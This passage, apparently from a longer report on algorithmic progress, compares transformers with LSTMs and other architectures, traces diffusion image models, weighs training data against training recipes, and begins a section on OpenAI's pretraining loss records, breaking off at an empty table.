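Two features of the set-up may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. The team followed an older recipe and let the LSTM's training corrections reach back only 32 tokens, which may have limited what it could learn. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs do worst in the later parts of much longer passages. The transformer's advantage could well have been larger with passages of a thousand tokens or more.

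Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier studies with differing results. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers for speech also improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure transformer translation systems and systems that combined a transformer with an LSTM. The mixed systems still contained attention, so this result conflicts less with the others than it seems to.

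The factor of 2 for mixtures of experts may also be too low. A reader of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* pointed out in a comment that these models need a different amount of text than ordinary transformers do to make the best use of the same compute. Most published comparisons don't adjust for this, so they understate the gain. If the gain also grows with scale, the transformer's 72% share is too high.

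### Progress depends on the baseline

When a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. If a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its methods, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain of its models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so by that comparison measured progress is zero.

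This affects how to interpret Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only made it larger, a study like theirs could still have recorded steady software progress for years. Some of that progress would be the delayed benefit of a single invention, which developers could get only by buying more compute.

Estimates that compare transformers with other transformers are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that architectures, optimizers and the like have improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author claims no expertise in training such models and offers the number as a rough guess. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year when the text and the model size stay the same. Both rates are far below the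 tenfold a year that Anson Ho considers most likely for all of training.

The distortion is small if the baseline is recent. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the gain is 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company can test its 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5. A year's growth in compute therefore inflates the result far less than a decade's growth does when the baseline is an LSTM.

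### Whether another design would have served

These experiments compare the transformer with the network it replaced, but other designs might have used the extra compute just as well. Most of them try to avoid the growing amount of compute that attention needs as passages get longer. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, as an LSTM does, but updates it by a rule that chips can apply to many tokens in parallel. Hybrid models combine Mamba-style layers with a smaller number of attention layers, so that the model can still look up exact words from much earlier in the text. Nvidia and Alibaba both released hybrids in 2025, which suggests that they wanted to use less attention but were not ready to remove it entirely.

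The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM with a larger memory, and its main type of layer no longer has to process tokens in sequence during training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers across models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and training sets of 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same compute, the xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss. The number of operations it performs also grows only in proportion to the length of the passage, so its compute advantage should increase as passages get longer.

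The largest of these models have about 240 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the MIT experiments, so this is the stronger evidence about scale. However, the team has an interest in the outcome, because one member, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. The evidence also concerns average loss, and a network with a fixed-size memory can have a good average loss and still do badly when a task requires it to recall one exact detail from a long document.

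If the result holds more widely, the poor scaling in the MIT experiments was due to the old LSTM design rather than to recurrent networks in general. That would weaken the claim that language models needed attention in particular. The transformer's historical contribution would still be almost as large, because the xLSTM appeared only in 2024 and its designers could draw on seven years of experience with transformers. In 2017 the practical alternatives were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and the transformer beat both with less compute.

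A new architecture is now also at a disadvantage because chip makers and programmers have spent years speeding up the transformer's operations. A design that needs somewhat fewer operations can still take longer to train if chips carry them out less efficiently.

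## Image generators: fast progress before transformers took over

Text-to-image systems also improved very quickly in 2021 and 2022, but most of the best ones used a transformer only to process the prompt. They produced the image with a U-Net, a network made mainly of convolutions, which combine each point of an image with its near neighbours. Developers later used transformers to produce the image as well.

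### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program takes an image x₀, picks a noise level at random and mixes in random noise ε:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

The image is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost gone when a is close to 0. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) used 1,000 noise levels. The network receives the noisy image x and the noise level, and predicts the noise ε. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

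To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, runs the network, removes part of the predicted noise and repeats this, often 50 to 250 times. A single step would produce a blur, because countless pictures are compatible with pure noise and a network trained on squared error predicts roughly their average. As the noise falls, fewer pictures remain possible and the details become sharper.

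A network called a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. Attention layers in the image network then link each region of the picture to the relevant words, with the queries coming from the image and the keys and values from the prompt.

On its own this makes the picture follow the prompt only loosely, so developers exaggerate the prompt's effect with a method called classifier-free guidance. The network also learns to predict noise without a prompt. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, left out the text for 10% of examples when they trained Google's Imagen. At each step of generation, the program makes both predictions and combines them:

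guided prediction = ε without prompt + s × (ε with prompt − ε without prompt)

If the two predictions for one point are 0.20 and 0.25, a weight s of 7.5 gives 0.575. A high weight makes the picture match the prompt better but reduces variety and can produce garish colours.

Guidance was a simple change with a large effect. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues found that it cut their text-to-image model's Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 23.3 to 12.6. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better.

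### Stable Diffusion

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest took as much computing as a single V100 chip does in 150 to 1,000 days. Rombach and colleagues instead ran the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrink an image to a smaller grid of numbers and restore it. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into a grid of 4,096 numbers. The diffusion model works only on this grid, and the autoencoder turns the finished grid into pixels in one pass.

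Compression greatly reduced the computation per pass. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories, a leading pixel-based model needed about 1,120 billion operations per pass and had an FID of 10.9 without guidance. A latent diffusion model reached 10.6 with 104 billion operations. Rombach and colleagues measured a smaller reduction in total training compute for pictures of bedrooms, where their model used a quarter of a pixel-based model's training resources and produced slightly worse results. Shrinking each side of the image 32-fold, however, lost too much detail. Both models in the ImageNet comparison were U-Nets, so this gain did not come from the transformer.

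Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which follows this design, in August 2022. By then, models built on U-Nets had overtaken the original DALL-E, which used a transformer to generate an image as a sequence of tokens. The FIDs below are for images generated from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Network that makes the image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, 2021 | Transformer | 17.9 |
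| Latent diffusion, 2021 | U-Net | 12.6 |
| GLIDE, 2021 | U-Net | 12.2 |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | U-Net | 10.4 |
| Imagen, 2022 | U-Net | 7.3 |

These models differ in data, size and method, so the table does not isolate the effect of the network architecture. Transformers that predict image tokens also remained viable. Peebles and Xie cite one from 2022 that kept improving up to 20 billion parameters.

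The training data came mostly from the web, where many pictures already have a short description attached, so nobody had to label them by hand. The latent diffusion model for text prompts was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. *LAION-5B* (2022) expanded the public supply to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. It filtered the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, and used them to reproduce models including Stable Diffusion.

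The compute was modest by the standards of language models. Li, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, retrained the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2 on small images for up to 600,000 steps of 2,048 images each. A forward pass on one image takes 86 billion multiplications and as many additions. Including the backward pass, the full run comes to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. Training on larger images, as Stability AI did, takes several times more compute per step, but the total would still be far below GPT-3's.

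This U-Net already contains transformer parts, and attention accounts for 39% of its compute per pass. In SDXL, the larger successor from 2023, the share is 64%, because its designers put many more transformer blocks into the layers that work on a coarse version of the image. When Li and colleagues trained both U-Nets on the same data, SDXL's reached the same score for matching the prompt with about half the training compute. Widening the older U-Net to a similar size also raised its score, but used compute less efficiently. Developers were therefore getting some of the benefit of attention well before they gave up convolutions.

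### A larger text encoder or a larger image network

Imagen's text encoder was T5-XXL, a transformer with 4.6 billion parameters that Google had trained on text alone. Imagen's main U-Net had 2 billion parameters and produced an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, which two smaller U-Nets enlarged. Saharia and colleagues found that using a larger text encoder improved realism and the match to the prompt much more than using a larger main U-Net did.

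The choice of text encoder mattered mainly for difficult prompts. T5-XXL and CLIP's much smaller text encoder performed about equally on COCO captions. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts covering areas including counting, colours and spatial relations, human raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories.

Saharia and colleagues kept the parameters of Imagen's text encoder, T5-XXL, fixed and could compute its output for every caption in advance, so a larger encoder added little to the compute needed to train Imagen. The compute-intensive step, pretraining the encoder on a huge text corpus, had already happened. Counting only Imagen's own training compute would therefore leave out a large contribution from a transformer and the text it was trained on, which makes it harder to separate the causes of progress.

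### A transformer for the image itself

Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with what they called a Diffusion Transformer. It cuts the compressed image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. With 2-by-2 patches, a 32-by-32 compressed image becomes 256 tokens, and attention relates each token to all the others at every layer.

"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" compared 12 versions of a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, with four network sizes and three patch sizes. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens and at least quadruples the compute per pass. This improved image quality considerably, although it hardly changed the number of parameters. Versions with similar compute per pass had similar FIDs (a measure of image quality), whether the compute came from a larger network or from smaller patches, so compute predicted quality better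 than parameter count did.

Using more steps to generate an image could not make up for a smaller network. One version used 81 trillion operations per image over 1,000 steps and had an FID of 25.9. The next larger version used 15 trillion operations over 128 steps and had a better FID of 23.7.

With guidance, the best Diffusion Transformer reached an FID of 2.27, against 3.60 for the best earlier latent U-Net, and used about 15% more compute per pass. Without guidance, the transformer scored 9.62 and the U-Net 10.56. Changing the network lowered the FID by about 1 point in either case, while guidance lowered it by about 7 points for both networks. The comparison was not matched, because the two models used different autoencoders and the transformer trained for 7 million steps. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that does not use diffusion, had already reached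 2.30.

### U-Nets and transformers under the same conditions

Closer comparisons were less favourable to the transformer at first. In *Exploring Transformer Backbones for Image Diffusion Models* (2022), the best transformer had an FID of 14.1 on ImageNet, worse than the comparable U-Net's 13.1, though the U-Net had trained for 1.8 times as many steps.

Li and colleagues removed more of the differences by giving both networks the same images, captions, text encoder and autoencoder. They scored the results with TIFA, in which a separate model answers questions about each picture to check whether it fits the prompt. After 250,000 steps, the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.80, and a transformer with slightly more parameters scored 0.78. The transformer also used about 2.6 times as much compute per step, so it would have been further behind at equal compute. They attribute the U-Net's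 advantage to its convolutions, which have a useful built-in assumption that nearby points belong together, whereas a transformer has to learn this from the data.

A later comparison, *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), found that a transformer's performance depended heavily on its design. A design called U-ViT, with 2.3 billion parameters, beat the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2 and did at least as well as SDXL's U-Net, which has 2.4 billion. Another transformer design trailed SDXL's U-Net even when scaled up to 7.6 billion parameters. U-ViT puts the prompt and the image patches into a single sequence, but it also borrows the U-Net's direct connections from early layers to late ones.

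None of these experiments fits a separate scaling curve to each kind of network, as Gundlach and colleagues did for LSTMs and transformers. So there is no good estimate of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain for images, and it is unclear whether that gain grows with scale.

Developers switched to transformers anyway. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a smaller image model, attributes the change to how predictably Diffusion Transformers improve with size and compute, and names Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as examples. The shared architecture also lets image developers adopt training methods worked out for language models.

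The switch also seems to have changed which part of the system works out a sentence's meaning. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed the context from the text encoder's output. They replaced the representation of each word in a prompt with that word's average representation across many unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. The image network received the words and their order, but no information about how they related to one another.

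Three recent transformer-based generators worked well with the stripped-down text. For most models and sets of prompts, a judging model rated the resulting pictures no worse than the normal ones at least 65% of the time. For two older U-Net generators, the rate was 4% (SDXL) and 0.2% (Stable Diffusion 2.1). The transformer and U-Net systems differ in many ways, but in a smaller test that used the same T5 encoder for both networks, the transformer still scored 68% and the U-Net 26%.

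Imagen's lesson about text encoders may therefore apply mainly to U-Nets, which seem to need another network to interpret the sentence first. The transformers had limits too. The rate was 42% to 57% with long, detailed prompts and 24% to 37% with prompts for pictures containing written words. Spingarn and colleagues also took their averages from the output of large encoders, so they have not yet shown that a generator trained with a simple list of words would do as well.

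### Better captions

Image descriptions from the web are often vague or leave out most of what is in the picture. If a photo of someone with a red umbrella is captioned only "our holiday", the model can't learn from the caption what a red umbrella looks like. Developers therefore began using another model to write a fuller description of each training image.

The best-known example is OpenAI's DALL-E 3, described in the 2023 paper *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Because a new product differs from its predecessor in more than its captions, a controlled test is a better guide to their effect. Li and colleagues used the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2 and a fixed set of 250 million images. In half of the cases, they replaced the original text with one of five descriptions written by a captioning model, which raised the average number of different nouns per image from 7.0 to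 12.8.

| After 250,000 training steps | Original captions | With synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA (match to the prompt) | 0.810 | 0.835 |
| ImageReward (predicted human preference) | 0.345 | 0.524 |
| FID (lower is better) | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The captions made the images match the prompts better but did not make them more realistic, as measured by FID. The gain in prompt matching, measured by TIFA, was slightly larger than the gap between the U-Net and the transformer in the same group's experiments.

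For U-Nets, Li and colleagues found that TIFA rises in proportion to C^0.02, where C is compute, so ten times the compute raises it by about 5%. By that formula, going from 0.810 to 0.835 would take about 4.6 times the compute. This estimate is rough because the exponent has only one significant digit, and rounding alone makes any factor from about 3 to 8 possible. It also leaves out the compute used to run the captioning model.

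*Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers* reports the same effect for transformers, with more informative captions improving the match between picture and prompt.

### How real the pictures look

By 2026 most people could no longer reliably identify generated pictures. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (December 2026), Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das report for Epoch AI that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, they did so 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

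That fall can't be credited to the transformer, because data, compute, guidance and network all changed over those years, and Midjourney does not publish its designs. A 2025 Microsoft study by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), pictures from GANs, the older technology, fooled participants most often, 55% of the time. The researchers also credited the training data, more than the architecture, for the look of a model's images.

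Detection rates also depend on which pictures participants see. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), a study with more than 50,000 participants, found that accuracy varied with scene complexity, visible flaws, viewing time and whether a person had selected the best images beforehand. A difference of a few points between two surveys may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the generators.

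### Whether the transformer was needed

Image generators could produce pictures without a pure transformer. They improved sharply in 2021 and 2022 using U-Nets, and much of that improvement came from compression, guidance and large collections of captioned images. Even in 2024, a good U-Net could match or beat several transformer designs of similar size. But the successful U-Nets contained attention layers, and all of these text-to-image systems relied on a transformer to process the prompt, so it is unclear how far image generation would have come without any attention.

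Image generators needed the transformer less than language models did, so their progress without it doesn't show that language models could have done without it too. Convolutions suit images because neighbouring points usually belong to the same object, whereas a word may depend on another a thousand tokens earlier. A diffusion model also revises the whole picture dozens of times, so it has repeated chances to make distant parts consistent, while GPT-style models fix each token before they produce the next. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM in using parallel chips mattered a great deal for text, but it hardly existed for images because a U-Net can already process all parts of an image at once during training.

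## The same models trained on older and newer text

Better captions improved image generators without any change to the network. Some researchers think better text did even more for language models, and that studies of "algorithmic progress" have wrongly credited algorithms with much of the benefit. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, by training models with each year's methods on each year's text.

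### The case for text

The best-known defence of this idea is *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, from August 2025. In it, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters, who usually measure compute and call everything else algorithmic, should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data.

Millidge compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 is far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to Qwen3's corpus. That corpus is also much larger, and training on more text takes more compute, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the type of text from the effects of more text and compute.

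Millidge also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would be much worse if its developers had trained it on text like GPT-3's, even if they had enough of it. Nobody has released such a model, so it is easy to mistake the benefit of better text for a benefit of scale. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. This spending shows how much developers value good data, but not how much compute the data saves them.

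Part of the claimed gain may be limited to the kinds of tasks that are tested. Millidge compares it to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores, because developers increasingly choose training text that resembles the tests. Llama 2 may still know more than newer models about subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

Millidge admitted to having little detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would use a fixed amount of compute to train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 text and on 2025 text.

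### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public corpus, which gave 49 combinations. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule. The oldest recipe came from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

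The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and is a public counterpart of GPT-2's WebText. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers filtered the pages with a classifier, a small model trained to predict which ones will improve a language model.

Patel and Han used five training compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens.

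Patel and Han could not use loss to compare the corpora, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training text, as the earlier Wikipedia example showed. Testing each model on held-back text from its own corpus would be no fairer, since repetitive advertisements are easy to predict but a model learns little from them. Loss is still a fair measure within one corpus, and they used it there to choose the model sizes.

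To compare corpora, the researchers used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they trained at least three models with different random seeds for each point on their curves of score against compute. They then found the least compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the old one's score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
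|---|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15 |

On these benchmarks, better text therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes did.

### Why the two gains do not multiply

If the gains were independent, the newest recipe on the newest text would need 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times, less compute than the oldest recipe on the oldest text. Patel and Han measured the joint gain directly and found 1.57 a year, which over six years is

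1.57⁶ ≈ 15

The low and high ends of the yearly range give 11 and 20, both below 44, so the reported uncertainty does not explain the shortfall. The joint gain would have to be 1.88 a year to reach 44.

The division of credit therefore depends on the order, as in the earlier example with two budgets and two methods. Here, both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point. If the newer text comes first, it saves a factor of 12 and leaves a factor of 1.25 for the recipe, so text gets 92% of the joint gain, measured in orders of magnitude. If the recipe comes first, it saves a factor of 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the text, whose share falls to 52%. The average of the two shares is 72%.

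Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they modeled each of the 49 scores as an average plus one amount for the recipe and another for the corpus. This model explained 88% of the variation in the scores.

The two results are compatible because one concerns scores at a fixed amount of compute and the other concerns how far compute can be cut without lowering the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newer text adds 4 points, a newer recipe adds 2, and both together add exactly 6. If a tenfold cut in compute lowers every model's score by 4 points, newer text reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10, the newer recipe by 10^(2/4) ≈ 3.2, and both together by 10^(6/4) ≈ 32, the product of the two separate factors. But if the model with both improvements loses 5 points for every tenfold cut, the joint reduction is only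 a factor of 10^(6/5) ≈ 16, even though the score gains still add up.

Such a difference in slope is plausible. The weakest models may still be close to guessing, where scores rise slowly with compute, while the best may have reached a steeper part of the curve. The 88% is also less precise than it looks, because Patel and Han trained only one model for each of the 49 combinations. The other 12% mixes noise with real interactions, and because it is averaged over all 49 combinations, it can be small even if the newest recipe and the newest text interact strongly.

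The joint rate is also far below the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, which would amount to about 730-fold over six years. Patel and Han suggest several reasons for the gap. Some methods help mainly at larger scale or with longer passages, and the experiment left out better tokenizers, synthetic text and data written by experts. Different text might also have produced better results on harder tests, such as programming problems.

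### How developers improve a corpus

Most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplied most of GPT-3's text. FineWeb, a 2024 corpus of 15 trillion tokens, shows how developers turn such an archive into training text. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a corpus built from FineWeb, lists the main steps:

1. Extract the main text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other clutter.
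2. Drop adult sites with a blocklist, keep only pages that a classifier rates as English with a score of at least 0.65, and remove very repetitive or low-quality pages.
3. Find and remove near-duplicates within each snapshot of the web. A method called MinHash gives each page a short fingerprint, so a program can find similar pages without comparing every pair in full.
4. Apply most of the rules that an earlier corpus, C4, used to remove poor pages.

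FineWeb's makers then added their own rules. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing duplicates, adding the C4 rules and adding the new rules each raised benchmark scores.

FineWeb-Edu is a much smaller version of FineWeb, filtered for educational value. Llama 3 70B rated pages, and a classifier that needed less compute learned from these ratings to score the whole corpus. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 left 5.4 trillion. The stricter version raised the combined benchmark score by about 2% and beat every other public corpus in the comparison, including the Pile, C4 and RefinedWeb.

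Filtering discards most web text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text several filters kept from a random sample of Common Crawl. The last row shows the main corpus of DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compares ways of selecting text from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
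| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Developers also choose how to mix sources. The Pile, for example, combines 22, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. The right mix depends on what the model is for.

### Learning from another model's output

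Developers can also use a model to generate the training text. Training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, as with DistilBERT, is called distillation.

DistilBERT needed only 3% of the larger model's training compute, but training both took 103%, so the first small model saved no compute overall. A small model does save compute for anyone who already has the larger model or can use its output cheaply, and the saving grows with each additional small model.

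In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called synthetic text and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, and cited Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and trained largely on synthetic text. But Ho was not convinced that the numbers added up, because some studies had tried to exclude such models and still found very fast software progress.

Developers also use synthetic text to stretch the limited supply of good human text, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, reports that its synthetic corpus BeyondWeb clearly beats the best public ones, but says good synthetic text is hard to make. The company has a commercial interest in the result.

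Patel and Han's experiment supports the general claim that text matters, but it leaves out the synthetic and expert-written data on which Millidge's argument mostly rests. The corpora they compared are mostly different selections from the same web pages, and better selection can bring only limited gains from a limited stock of text.

### Whether larger models benefit as much

The most serious doubt is whether the results hold for larger models. A small model can learn only a little, so the content of its training text matters a great deal. Patel and Han themselves suspect that filtering helps large models less, since those models can learn from mediocre text as well.

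Mohri and colleagues tested this with transformers of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied the five filters in the table above, and trained models for many passes on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version. They measured loss on three text collections separate from the training data. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but it gave better results than all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

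Even junk text added on purpose did surprisingly little harm. In one test, researchers added pages with the words in random order. Small models handled these pages badly, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled pages. A model can still learn from a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" that "France" and "Paris" are related.

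Developers still have reason to filter for now, because the larger the pool, the more training it takes before the unfiltered version does better. When Mohri and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens, it needed about one pass through the pool to overtake RefinedWeb's filter. With 10 billion tokens it needed about ten passes, so a pool 15 times larger took 150 times as much training. For the full 240 trillion tokens, they project a crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. Compute would take nearly five years to grow that much at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The projection extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

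Very strict filters may stop helping much sooner, because they leave so little text. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, while a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion under Chinchilla's rule. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best-rated part of a corpus began to get worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had gone through the same text too often. Adding lower-rated text helped, and more so as compute increased. The turning point depends on how much top-rated text there is.

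These results suggest that 12-fold is too high for leading models, but the gain from filtering does not disappear soon after 10¹⁹ FLOP. According to Gundlach and colleagues, DataComp-LM reported a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline in a study that used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

### Other corpora and other tests

Gundlach and colleagues note that most earlier web corpora in the same DataComp-LM study were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, and they used that factor in their own accounting. A 12-fold gain since 2019 can be consistent with this if most of the gain came from the newest filters. Patel and Han's rate of 1.51 a year would then be an average over several slow years and a few fast ones.

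The Pile appeared after OpenWebText and is far larger and more varied, but models trained on it did much worse in the experiment. Patel and Han point out that code, patents and medical papers probably help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. They also expect it to overtake OpenWebText at larger training budgets, where OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are too few. The 12-fold figure therefore depends on how well each corpus suits these ten tests, as well as on its general quality.

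Similarly, one recipe has to represent a whole year. GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, although it did better at the smaller ones and had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han attribute this to noisy benchmarks. They tuned mainly the learning rate, so they think the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their published ranges.

A separate, much rougher estimate gives a similar figure for text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests from the DataComp-LM project. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5, and better text,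 from FineWeb-Edu, for 8. These four factors were chosen to multiply to 600, so the 8 is an informed guess.

### What a saving in compute leaves out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure. Millidge (2026) makes the same argument in more detail in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, despite having earlier stressed the importance of data.

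One example is query-key normalization, which OLMo 2 uses. During training, the queries and keys in an attention layer can grow until one token gets almost all the attention weight, which can make training unstable in a large model. Normalization limits their size. Millidge notes that it barely changes the loss of a small model, so it would show almost no benefit in Patel and Han's comparison.

Other changes save memory. In grouped-query attention, several attention calculations share the same keys and values, so a chip has less to read each time the model generates a token. This helped developers extend the passages models can process from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands, but it doesn't reduce training compute as calculated by the 6ND rule. Mixtures of experts also made larger models practical. Millidge puts the largest at about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds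 of billions for the largest models that use every parameter for every token.

This argument has a limit, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and more than 30,000 times the compute of the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment. The old design could therefore already support a very large run, and the later changes must have mattered mainly for still larger models, longer passages and longer training. If the old recipe fails altogether under those conditions, no amount of extra compute would let it catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

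## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's records show about pretraining

Small experiments can't show what happens in the largest training runs, and the companies that do them rarely publish their measurements. So for two years, people outside the companies had to guess whether pretraining was still improving. OpenAI and Anthropic released their figures in November and December 2026.

### The claim that pretraining had stalled

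In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and long argued for larger models, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that "there is no wall". At the NeurIPS conference that December, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute kept growing while the supply of text did not.

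In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion, its largest model yet, under the name GPT-4.5. Altman warned that it would not top the benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that it had taken about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and found it a little better at everything, though in ways that were hard to point to. The critic Gary Marcus called it a "nothing burger". OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months.

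People who talked of a plateau mixed up several claims: that the loss had stopped falling however much a company spent, that it was still falling but models were no longer getting noticeably more useful, or that they were not improving enough to justify the price. Loss records can test the first directly.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argued there that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process: training a model to predict a very large corpus. Progress in prediction should therefore be worth tracking by itself.

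OpenAI tested 13 of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The test text was code from the company's own software, kept out of the training data. The results are in log-perplexity, another name for the loss. In the table, the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' charts.

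| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
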